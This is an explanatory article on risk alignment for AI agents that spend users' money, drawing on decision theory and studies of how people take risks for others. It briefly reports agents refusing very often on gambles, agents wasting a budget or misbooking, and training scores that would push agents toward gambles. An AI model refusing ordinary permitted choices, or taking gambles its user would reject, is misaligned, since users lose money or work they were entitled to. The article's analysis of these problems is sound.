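# How much risk AI agents take when they spend their users' money

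## What it means to take too much or too little risk with someone else's money

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for somebody. It is usually a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a brokerage account or a payment card. The person or firm whose money it spends, called the principal or the user, bears the gain or loss. In 2026 several large companies gave agents access to users' money. The brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers at the end of September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time and choose whether it must ask before each trade. On November 13 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets agents pay shops by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase.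 Agents are also starting to pay for online services. By the end of September the internet company Cloudflare had a system in closed testing that lets an agent automatically pay a small fee for each use, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

An agent's delegated budget is the money, credit or paid computing it may commit without asking each time. Robinhood customers give their agents such a budget unless they opt for confirmations. ChatGPT Wallet users don't yet, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026).

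An agent given a budget to spend has to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and it can accept too much or too little. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) count an agent as misaligned with its user when it acts too riskily or too cautiously. A risk mismatch is the gap between the risk an agent takes and the risk its user would want.

### Two tickets

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight. A refundable ticket costs $500. A non-refundable one costs $400, but there is a 15% chance that the traveller's plans change, in which case the traveller loses the $400 and has to buy a $500 ticket as well.

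| Ticket | Plans hold (85%) | Plans change (15%) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Non-refundable | $400 | $900 | $475 |

The last column gives the expected value of each option: the average outcome, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the non-refundable ticket that is 0.85 × $400 + 0.15 × $900 = $475. (Nobody ever pays $475 for this trip. They pay $400 or $900.)

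A risk-neutral traveller looks only at the expected cost and buys the non-refundable ticket. A risk-averse traveller will pay extra to avoid the uncertainty between a cost of $400 and one of $900. Suppose the airline offers to take on that risk for a fixed price, so that the traveller pays once and flies whatever happens. The certainty equivalent is the fixed price at which the traveller is indifferent between the offer and the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. Costs count as negative values, so if the traveller's certainty equivalent is a cost of $510, the premium is −$475 − (−$510) = $35. A risk-seeking traveller, who likes the uncertainty, would accept only a fixed price below $475 and so has a negative premium.

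Buying the refundable ticket in effect means paying $25 for certainty. Our traveller would pay up to $35 for that certainty, so they should have the refundable ticket. Someone with a certainty equivalent of $485 would pay a premium of only $10, so they should have the other ticket.

Circumstances push different users to different sides of that $25. A student with $600 in the bank should want the refundable ticket. After spending $400 on the other, the student could not afford a replacement, so a change of plan would mean missing the trip, which may be worse than a $900 bill. A firm that books a thousand such trips a year should want the non-refundable ticket. About 150 of the trips will need a second ticket, the firm will save about $25,000, and it comes out behind only if more than 200 trips change, which is very unlikely as long as the changes are independent of one another. (A strike that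 upsets half the trips at once would break this reasoning.)

For a traveller with a steady salary, $900 is only a nuisance, and the right ticket depends on temperament. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. Because they agree on the values and probabilities, an assistant given only that information could not choose correctly for both.

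The student and the nervous salaried traveller make the same choice for different reasons. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish how much an extra dollar is worth to someone from that person's attitude to risk, although economic models often combine the two into a single number. The agent can ignore the difference for one booking, but it matters over a year, because the student's caution should fade once a pay cheque arrives, while the nervous traveller's should not.

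Expected value also does not show the risk of ruin, which means losing the whole budget and having no further choices. If the traveller gives the agent $900 for the month, the bad outcome uses up all of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but almost nobody would regard them as the same bet. They also imagine an investing assistant so risk-seeking that it puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable crypto coins, with a tiny chance of winning billions and a very large chance of losing all the client's money. The client cannot count on later bets to recover the loss, since there will probably be no money left to bet.

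### What the user would want

The certainty equivalent says what a given person would accept. It leaves open which version of the person to ask. "What the user would want" could mean what the user would choose if they did the job themselves, what they would choose if they were well informed about the odds and the alternatives, or what they told the agent to do. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar line between revealed preferences, which best explain how someone actually behaves, deep preferences, which would best satisfy the person's values, and stated preferences. (A well-informed choice is not quite the same as a deep preference. People can know all the odds and still act against what they care about.)

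These standards can lead to three different purchases. Clatterbuck and colleagues reprint a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how $10,000 would have grown in three model portfolios between 1970 and 2014. The conservative portfolio, mostly bonds and cash, would have reached $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14%. The moderate one would have reached $676,126, with a maximum loss of 32.3%, and the aggressive one $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

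Suppose an investor tells her agent to "go for growth", which points to the aggressive portfolio. Her account history shows that she mostly holds bonds and has sold shares after every fall, so left to herself she would end up with something like the conservative portfolio. After someone shows her the table and explains that she has thirty years until retirement, she decides that she could sit through losing a third of her savings but not nearly half, and picks the moderate portfolio. Whichever of the three the agent buys, it can claim to have done what she wanted, based on her instruction, her past behaviour or her informed choice.

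Of these standards, the user's instruction is the easiest to check, and following it leaves the user in control, but short instructions leave a lot out. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines a user who asks for a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It had permission for every payment and every merchant delivered, but the trip is nothing like what the user asked for. Wagman thinks an agent's instructions should include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which this user never wrote.

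Copying what users would do themselves suits an agent that stands in for them, which Clatterbuck and colleagues call a proxy. They contrast it with an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk is set by the developer and which the user picks from a menu, much as savers pick a fund. But copying users' choices also copies their mistakes. Someone who makes the safe choice for every investment will very probably retire with far less than a mixed portfolio would have produced, and may be quite averse to that outcome too. The well-informed standard avoids this, but it lets somebody else decide what a well-informed user would think, which raises the problem of paternalism.

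A reasonable working rule for spending is that the agent stays within the user's instruction, makes the well-informed choice where the instruction leaves room, and asks when the standards disagree by an amount the user would notice. Asking is worth the minute it takes the investor to answer, because the wrong portfolio could cost her a large part of her savings. Estimating a person's attitude to risk from their answers to questions or their past behaviour is a separate and difficult problem.

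People also disagree about whether a mismatch matters when things turn out well. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a cautious client whose adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and wins, leaving her slightly richer than safe investments would have. The bet deprived her of something if she minds the risk itself, but not if she values caution only as a means to money. This dispute matters less for judging an agent than it might seem, because an agent that makes such bets will make them again, and on either view the client has reason to object before the next one.

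### Attitude, odds and execution

A good or bad outcome does not show whether the agent took the right amount of risk. Suppose the trip ends with a $900 bill for the earlier traveller, who should have had the refundable ticket at a $35 premium.

The agent may have put the chance of a change at 15%, registered that the trip could cost $900, and bought the non-refundable ticket anyway because it gave no weight to the spread of possible costs. In that case, its attitude to risk was wrong for this user. But an agent with exactly the traveller's attitude could have bought the same ticket because it wrongly put the chance at 5%. On that estimate the expected cost is $425, and declining to spend $75 more on the refundable ticket looks sensible even to a cautious person. The two tickets have the same expected cost when the chance of a change is 20%, so a risk-neutral agent that overestimates the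 odds can look timid. Or the agent may have chosen the refundable ticket but selected the wrong fare at the checkout, which is a failure to carry out its own plan. It can also fail after the purchase. If it buys the refundable ticket, the plans change and it doesn't claim the refund, the bill is $1,000, more than the trip should have cost with either ticket.

A large bill is not always the result of an error. The firm with a thousand trips should expect about 150 bills a year of $900 each, even when its policy is right for it.

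The remedy depends on which of these happened. Telling an agent to be more careful may correct its attitude to risk, but it will not stop the agent from clicking on the wrong fare. If the agent underestimated the odds that the trip would change, extra caution may lead it to buy the right ticket this time but make the user overpay on the next trip, where the dates are firm.

Testers can isolate a model's attitude to risk by stating the odds and asking it only to choose, so that it has nothing to estimate or carry out. In one experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, and repeated each choice fifty times. The results cover only attitude, and the researchers caution that answers to such lotteries are not guaranteed to predict what a model does as an agent.

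Real spending usually mixes all three causes. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the company Maxio, caught his agent wasting $1,000 worth of model usage over one weekend. The agent could have run up that bill by knowingly gambling on a long shot, badly underestimating the work involved, or getting stuck in a loop. In Wagman's holiday, the wrong weekend looks like a failure of execution, while the non-refundable fare could reflect either the agent's attitude to risk or its estimate of the odds. Those two are difficult to separate even in people. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people treat low, middling and high probabilities differently, and that it is hard to tell whether they weigh risks in an unusual way or reason badly about probability. With an agent, the user can at least have it write down, before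 it pays, what odds it assumes and what it intends to buy, and then compare the note with what happened. This works only as far as the note reflects what actually drove the choice.

### What caution costs

If an agent always buys the refundable ticket, its user never gets a $900 bill, but a risk-neutral user loses $25 a trip on average. The firm with a thousand trips would spend an extra $25,000 a year on protection it does not need. This loss does not appear on any statement, and because every bill is $500, nobody has a reason to complain.

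Some philosophers nevertheless think that taking too little risk is better than taking too much. Lara Buchak, whose argument Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, holds that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in that car, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to ride without seat belts.

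Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to worse outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of better ones. If a financial planner is more cautious than the client, the client loses a chance at future income, which has the same kind of value as money already in the bank. Treating the loss as worse than the missed gain assumes a strong form of risk aversion from the start. The objection seems right for amounts that a user can absorb. In Schwab's table, the conservative portfolio ends about $500,000 behind the aggressive one, and a client who wanted the aggressive one would have good reason to mind. Buchak's asymmetry is more convincing near ruin, because changing the instructions can still help a client who has missed a gain but not one whose account is empty.

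Caution can also waste the user's time or leave the job undone. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button", and an agent that refuses to choose leaves the user to do the work. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol treated most gambles as arithmetic and was close to risk-neutral. A user could therefore go from too much caution to too little just by switching models.

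## What people do when they risk other people's money

People who invest or shop for others face much the same decision as an AI agent spending its user's money. Psychologists and economists study this decision by comparing the risky choices people make for themselves with those they make for someone else. They call the gap a self-other difference.

A risk mismatch can occur even when the self-other difference is zero. If a risk-tolerant delegate buys for a cautious client exactly what she would buy for herself, the client ends up with a portfolio he would have refused.

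### The average difference is close to zero

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. For each result, they calculated an effect size: the average difference in risk between choices for others and choices for oneself, divided by how much choices vary between people. A positive number means people took more risk for others. The overall effect size was 0.009, which is close to zero, but some kinds of choice showed a difference.

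| Kind of choice | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money, all choices | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |
| Money, only gains possible | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 |
| Money, only losses possible | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 |
| Money, a gain on offer but a loss possible | −0.020 | −0.202 to 0.162 |
| Medical treatment | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Relationships | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |

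Most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Both tendencies seem to weaken when people choose for others, which brings them closer to risk neutrality. The shifts are small. An effect size of −0.264 means that a random person choosing for somebody else is more cautious than a random person choosing for themselves about 57% of the time. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between choosing for oneself and for others in choices that offer a gain with a possible loss, as investments usually do.

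The other large meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found slightly more risk-taking for others, with an effect size of 0.10. That is within the first estimate's margin of error, which extends to 0.109, so the two reviews differ less than their headline findings suggest. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* (Fede, Jefferson and Romines, 2026) summarises what changed the result. People took more risk when they were choosing for strangers, when the choice was about gains, and when the consequences were hypothetical. They were more careful when choosing for vulnerable people, such as patients, and when health or safety was at stake.

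A smaller meta-analysis, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves if losses were possible (effect size 0.33), and found no difference if they weren't. The reviews therefore disagree about gains, and about gambles that mix gains and losses. None of them supports the popular idea that people are generally reckless with other people's money.

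### Experiments that point opposite ways

Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?*, did find more risk-taking for others. Participants filled in a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The riskier lottery became more attractive with each row, so the row where a participant switched to it showed how risk-averse they were. Participants filled in the list once for themselves and once for an anonymous stranger who would receive the winnings, and they also guessed what the stranger would choose. They were less risk-averse for the stranger than for themselves, and less risk-averse than they believed the stranger to be. The second comparison comes closer to showing a mismatch with the recipient's wishes, because participants took risks they thought the stranger would not want.

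Eriksen and Kvaløy (2010) found the opposite in *Myopic Investment Management*. Their participants decided how much of a client's money to put into a risky investment, and they invested less than people investing their own money. In the original version of this task, each dollar invested is lost with a probability of two thirds and otherwise earns $2.50, an average profit of about 17 cents. Investing less therefore reduces the client's profit on average, although a risk-averse client might prefer that.

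Only the second experiment involved possible losses, but this can't fully explain the different results, because Füllbrunn and Luhan found both patterns in tasks with possible losses. In one study they measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. People typically want a possible gain of about twice the possible loss before they will gamble. According to the review in Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga's *Risk-taking on behalf of others* (2020), participants were less loss-averse when deciding for others than for themselves if they had nothing at stake, but the difference disappeared when both shared the same payoffs. In a later study by Füllbrunn and Luhan with an investment task, participants invested less for others than for themselves, with or without shared payoffs.

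Demnitz (2020), in *Risky Choices on Behalf of Others*, tabulated experiments like these by task and payment and still found conflicting results. In two experiments with the same kind of choice and the same payment method, people in one were less risk-averse for others than for themselves, while people in the other showed no difference.

Part of the explanation may be that individuals aren't consistent either. Eriksen and colleagues gave 190 Norwegian students three tasks, each done once for themselves and once for somebody else. In the task with real money, the students picked one of six lotteries, ranging from a sure 100 kroner to an even chance of 7 or 250 kroner. With the lotteries numbered from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest), their average choice was 3.98 for themselves and 3.88 for another student. But only 41% picked the same lottery both times, while 32% took more risk for the other student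 and 27% took less.

The other two tasks were hypothetical. In one, students chose between a job with a secure income and one that might double the income or cut it by a third. Of these students, 42% would take the riskier job themselves and 32% would recommend it to somebody else. Only 3% of the students took more risk for others in all three tasks, or less in all three. An average near zero can therefore result from many individual differences that cancel out, and these differences matter to a client who has only one delegate.

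The students also expected other participants to take more risk with somebody else's money than with their own, but on average participants did not.

### Larger sums and professional advisers

Most of these experiments involve small sums. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, in *Do we become more cautious for others...?*, tested whether people become more careful when more money is at stake. In the first experiment, 120 participants chose between sure amounts and gambles of equal expected value. Some were offered hypothetical sums of £50,000 to £1 million, and others £5 to £100. They picked the gamble 34% of the time for a stranger and 29% of the time for themselves, and the difference did not depend significantly on the size of the sums.

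In a second experiment, with 276 people and some real payments, participants took more risk for others than for themselves, but only with the larger sums. Those sums were no more than £50, so the result is weak evidence of how people would handle someone's life savings. Neither experiment found the extra caution that people show in medical decisions.

Training and rules could make professionals more careful than students. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals and registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance. In the first, 271 financial advisers at a trade union chose between a safe and a risky pension plan, either for themselves or for a client. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9, they averaged 3.45 for themselves and 3.19 for clients,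 but the difference was not significant. Local government leaders and hospital staff who faced a decision about layoffs showed no difference between choosing for themselves and for a colleague. A general sample of employees with a salary problem showed no self–other difference either.

The wording of a choice affected people's decisions more than whose money it was. In all four experiments, people favoured the risky option more when the same outcomes were described as losses, and this effect was equally strong when they decided for themselves and for others.

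These experiments are evidence against a large difference, such as the effect sizes of −0.66 to −0.78 that Polman and Wu found for hypothetical high-stakes decisions, but the experiments were too small to rule out a difference of 0.10. The advisers may be an exception. When Mayiwar looked only at which plan the advisers picked, not how strongly they preferred it, they chose the risky one less often for clients. That analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with a 1990 study by Roszkowski and Snelbecker, in which financial professionals invested more conservatively for clients than for themselves.

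### How pay changes the choice

In many of these experiments, the delegate earned nothing from the other person's gamble. Real fund managers often earn money from their clients' gambles, and their contracts can make a bad gamble attractive to them.

Suppose a client gives a delegate $10,000 to invest for a year. One investment is certain to gain $200. Another has a 50% chance of gaining $3,000 and a 50% chance of losing $4,000. The delegate receives 10% of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss, an arrangement known as limited liability.

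| | Sure investment | Gamble wins | Gamble loses | Gamble, expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegate receives | $20 | $300 | $0 | $150 |
| Client's gain or loss after the fee | $180 | $2,700 | −$4,000 | −$650 |

A risk-neutral client would refuse the gamble, and a risk-averse client would have even more reason to refuse. The delegate risks only missing out on $20, so even a cautious delegate will probably take the gamble. If the delegate also had to pay 10% of any loss, the gamble would be worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $400 = −$50 to them, and they would prefer the sure $20, even though their attitude to risk had not changed.

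Competition can do the same thing. Suppose the delegate's firm pays a bonus only to its best manager, and this delegate is $2,000 behind the leader with one decision left. The delegate can't win the bonus by taking the sure $200, but has a half chance of winning it by taking the gamble if the leader's total doesn't change.

A flat fee removes the delegate's reason to gamble, but the delegate may still take too little risk. If clients leave after a bad year and merely stay after a good one, the delegate has a reason to turn down risks the clients would want.

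Experiments mostly bear this out. When Füllbrunn and Luhan introduced limited liability into their investment task, people took more risk for others. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested a large random sample with contracts that protected the decision-maker from losses and with contests between decision-makers. Both strongly increased the risk people took for others, compared with having no such incentives. The published version (2019) describes people responding "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", though more altruistic participants responded less. Eriksen and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirchler and co-authors in which finance professionals who were behind in a ranking took more risk than those ahead.

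People don't always take more risk with other people's money when their pay rewards it. In a study by Kling and co-authors, which the same review covers, students acting as agents largely respected their clients' risk preferences even when their pay rewarded more risk. Fede and colleagues had 38 people choose between a sure 25 cents and a gamble that could win or lose $1 or $5. Participants gambled 55% of the time when another person would bear a loss and 46% when they would bear it themselves. Letting them keep the winnings while the other person took the losses made no significant difference. With so few people and such small sums, the study is only weak evidence against an effect of pay.

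However, the experiment fits poorly with the idea that choosing for others makes people more risk-neutral. The gamble had an expected value of zero, so a risk-neutral person would always have taken the 25 cents.

### Advisers who buy for clients what they buy for themselves

A delegate with no conflict of interest can still misjudge what the client wants by assuming that the client is like them, which psychologists call projection. The best evidence comes from the accounts of Canadian financial advisers and their clients. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and co-authors (2017) found that the identity of a client's adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and other characteristics. How advisers invested their own money strongly predicted how they invested their clients' money.

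Cautious clients choosing cautious advisers can't explain the whole pattern, because the adviser still mattered when the researchers compared the same client's portfolio under different advisers. Those choices might still explain part of it without any projection.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that the advisers also made the same mistakes as their clients. With their own money, they traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds, and they kept doing so after leaving the industry. That suggests most of them believed in their own advice. Changing how such advisers are paid would do little for a client who wants a different level of risk.

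### What could carry over to an AI agent

An AI model owns no money and has no career to protect, so some of these explanations apply to it only indirectly, if at all.

Emotional distance is the explanation that transfers least well to AI agents. It holds that people feel less fear and excitement about somebody else's money, and so make choices closer to risk-neutral. Consistent with this, *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* found that risk-averse people took more risk for a stranger and risk-seeking people took less, though neither group changed its choices for a friend. Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey, in *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses*, found that people gambled more after a loss than after a gain, and that this effect was smaller when they were playing for someone else. But Mayiwar's professionals reported only slightly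 less arousal when deciding for others.

A model has no money of its own to feel more strongly about than a user's. But it could have learned from human writing to choose differently for a person than for itself, and testers can check this directly.

*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* argues that people who expect blame for a bad result will prefer sure gains when they choose for others. The evidence on whether accountability makes people more cautious is mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others until they were made accountable for their choices. In one of Demnitz's experiments, participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, and having to justify the decision made them less cautious on behalf of strangers.

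A model can't lose a client, but its developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers. If raters mark down a visible loss more than a missed gain, the model may learn to be as cautious as a person who fears blame for losing someone else's money. The frequent refusals that Mikaelson and colleagues saw from Claude Opus 5.5 would fit this explanation, but they don't establish it.

The scores an AI agent gets in training are similar to a person's pay. Suppose a developer scores a trading agent 1 for a profit and 0 for anything else. The agent then gets the same score for losing $4,000 as for losing $4, so training will favour gambles much as the delegate's contract did. A user can create the same problem by telling an agent to finish first in a trading contest.

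Projection seems the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because it requires only a default attitude to risk, and models show one when testers offer them lotteries. The consequences could be larger than with human advisers. Clients can leave an adviser whose habits they dislike, and the errors of many advisers partly cancel out. If millions of people use the same model and say nothing about risk, its default could push all their spending in the same direction.

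In *Do as I Do* (Buckle and Luhan, 2023), each participant invests for themselves and then states how they would invest for a client, given each amount the client might have chosen to invest. A tester could study an AI agent in a similar way by varying only the amount the client chose to invest. If the agent's investments barely change, it is applying its own default to everyone.

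## Finding out how much risk the user wants

An agent needs information about each user to avoid assuming the same default risk tolerance for everyone. It can give them a questionnaire, follow their written instructions, have them make a few sample choices, or look at their past purchases. The same person can seem cautious by one method and bold by another.

### Questionnaires and past behaviour

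The simplest method is to ask the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a German survey of about 22,000 people in which a direct question about willingness to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of a person's general attitude. Answers about traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation were also informative.

A user's answer to a general question about risk may still be wrong for a particular purchase. In the German survey, people's attitudes to risk in areas such as driving, health and money correlated at only about 0.5. Someone who always arrives late at the airport may keep all their retirement savings in bonds. Questions about specific events ("How often do you miss your flight?") are narrower, but the answers may be inaccurate because people forget, remember bad trips best and like to present themselves well.

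Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) compared a questionnaire with lotteries in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. In one experiment, 254 people answered 30 questions about risky activities and filled in three lottery price lists with prizes of up to $10. They also described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as a change of career, and said which of two AI replies they preferred. One reply came from xAI's Grok 4.20, which tends to give riskier advice, and the other from OpenAI's more cautious GPT-5.6 Terra. The questionnaire predicted which people preferred the riskier advice, but the price lists did not. This is a point in favour of questionnaires, although few people would let an agent act on all the risky advice they like to read.

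An agent with access to a user's trading account or card history can see past decisions of the kind it will have to make, without relying on the user's memory. But the record rarely includes the options the user turned down. A traveller who bought a non-refundable ticket may have accepted the risk, or may never have noticed the refundable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking the user how satisfied they were with a recorded trade.

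For a new user, the agent could start from the average risk tolerance of similar people. In many studies, for example, women are more risk-averse than men on average, though some researchers doubt the finding. Because this approach treats the user as a member of a group, the agent should drop the estimate as soon as it has better information.

### Turning one choice into a number

An agent can calculate with sample choices. Suppose a user values $80 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing equally. The gamble's certainty equivalent is then $80, and the risk premium is $20.

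To apply this to other decisions, the agent needs a rule for how much different sums are worth to the user. Economists often use the formula *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*g*), where *x* is the amount of money and *g* measures risk aversion. With *g* = 0 the user is risk-neutral, and a higher *g* means more caution. (For *g* above 1, the formula needs dividing by 1−*g* so that more money still counts as better.) Since the user finds the two options equally good:

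80^(1−*g*) = 0.5 × 200^(1−*g*)

Dividing both sides by 200^(1−*g*) gives 0.4^(1−*g*) = 0.5. So 1−*g* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, which is about 0.76, and *g* is about 0.24.

Now the agent has to choose between $60 for certain and a 25% chance of $300. The certainty equivalent *c* of this gamble satisfies *c*^0.76 = 0.25 × 300^0.76, which gives about $48. The agent should take the $60, even though the gamble has an expected value of $75.

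This prediction depends heavily on the user's first answer. If the user had named $90 instead of $80, *g* would be about 0.13, the second gamble would be worth almost $61, and the agent should gamble. Few people can price a gamble to within $10, so one question is not enough when the options are this close.

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, tested an automated investment adviser that relied on a single choice to judge each person's attitude to risk. They asked 1,000 people in the UK to pick one of five lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes, and gave each lottery a value, *g*, to represent that attitude. Of these people, 742 went on to invest £50 over ten weeks. Some of them had the adviser, which used *g* to divide their money between a safe asset and riskier ones. The researchers paid out the final portfolio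 to only 100 of the 742.

| Prizes in points (even chance) | Assigned *g* | Share in the safe asset, weeks 4–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 760 or 760 | 3 | 93% |
| 640 or 900 | 2 | 89% |
| 560 or 1,040 | 0.8 | 76% |
| 320 or 1,440 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 40 or 1,660 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who can't decide between the third and fourth lotteries will have either three quarters or a fifth of their money in the safe asset, depending on which one they click.

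Investors whose adviser acted unless they overruled it had portfolios worth almost £7.50 more to them, measured in certainty equivalents, than those of people who invested alone. That is a large gain on £50, but the calculation assumes that the assigned *g* is the investor's true attitude to risk. The gain therefore shows that the adviser prevented mistakes, such as buying an asset that was always worse than a mix of the others, but not that a single lottery choice measures a person's attitude well.

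### What one number leaves out

The formula ignores loss aversion. Suppose the agent first gives the user the $80, then offers to swap it for the even chance of $200. The final outcomes are the same as before, so the formula predicts the user will still value the two options equally. But many people would refuse the swap because they would now be risking $80 they already have.

It also assumes that people treat large and small sums alike. A user with a *g* of 0.24 should be indifferent between $80,000 and an even chance of $200,000, but most people would take the $80,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Holt and Laury in which people became more cautious as real payoffs rose, but not as imaginary payoffs rose. A quiz about imaginary money will therefore probably make users seem more willing to take risks than they are.

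The value of *g* also depends on whether *x* includes the user's savings. The calculation above counted only the prize. If the user has $10,000 in the bank and *x* stands for their total wealth, the same answer gives a *g* of more than 40. Someone with that *g* and that much money would refuse to stake $200 on a coin toss however large the prize. An agent therefore can't take a value of *g* from one source and put it into a formula that defines *x* differently.

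The purpose of the money can reverse a user's choice. A user who needs $250 for rent tomorrow may sensibly prefer the 25% chance of $300, because $60 won't pay the rent.

Some common patterns of choice don't fit any version of the formula. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both decisions, the user can trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. No way of assigning values to the sums produces both answers. Economists call this the Allais paradox.

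### Choices against written instructions

Most users will tell an agent what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether an agent learns more from such instructions or from a person's choices. The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, and five were hard because the lotteries had similar expected values or many possible prizes. The other six tested for reversals like the Allais paradox.

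Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their earlier choices. The agents' picks could determine participants' bonuses, which gave participants a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with an agent's.

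For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's 13 earlier choices and the other saw the written instructions. The researchers measured each agent's match rate, the share of new pairs in which it picked the same lottery as the person.

| What the agent had | Match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
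| A description that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is small, though unlikely to be due to chance. Even the best of these agents scored only nine points higher than one with no information about the user. The standard economic method, a formula with a single *g* fitted to each person's choices, reached 75%, and the language model did no better.

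Just two choices matched the written instructions, as long as they came from the hard pairs or the Allais-type ones. Two easy choices gave only 68%, presumably because nearly everybody answers those the same way.

The instructions did worse mainly because people find them hard to write. Claude's descriptions averaged about 1,550 characters and people's about 240. People used "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude used "expected" and "value". Since Claude's descriptions did about as well as the choices themselves, an agent could ask the user to make a few choices, draft a description and let the user correct it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions were less useful, with a match rate of 71%, but the main results held.

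Choices gave a higher match rate than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions gave a higher rate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People who often showed Allais-type reversals were harder to predict by either method, especially from their instructions.

Users don't seem to know which method suits them well enough to choose it themselves. Ellis and Huang had participants pick which of the two agents should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

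When a user's past choices conflict with their instructions, an agent must decide what to do. Where the choices pointed to one lottery and the instructions to the other, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. A user who switches models could therefore get different purchases from the same instructions and history.

A match rate does not show the direction of the errors. Three agents could each disagree with their user on three of the 13 pairs, with one taking the riskier lottery all three times, another taking the safer one all three times, and the third making errors in both directions. All three would have a match rate of 77%, but the first would gamble too much with the user's money and the second too little. The rate also does not reflect how much the user loses from an error. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal lotteries counts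 the same as choosing one worth $50 less to the user. To find a risk mismatch, a tester would have to count the riskier and safer errors separately and compare the certainty equivalents of what the agent chose and what the user wanted.

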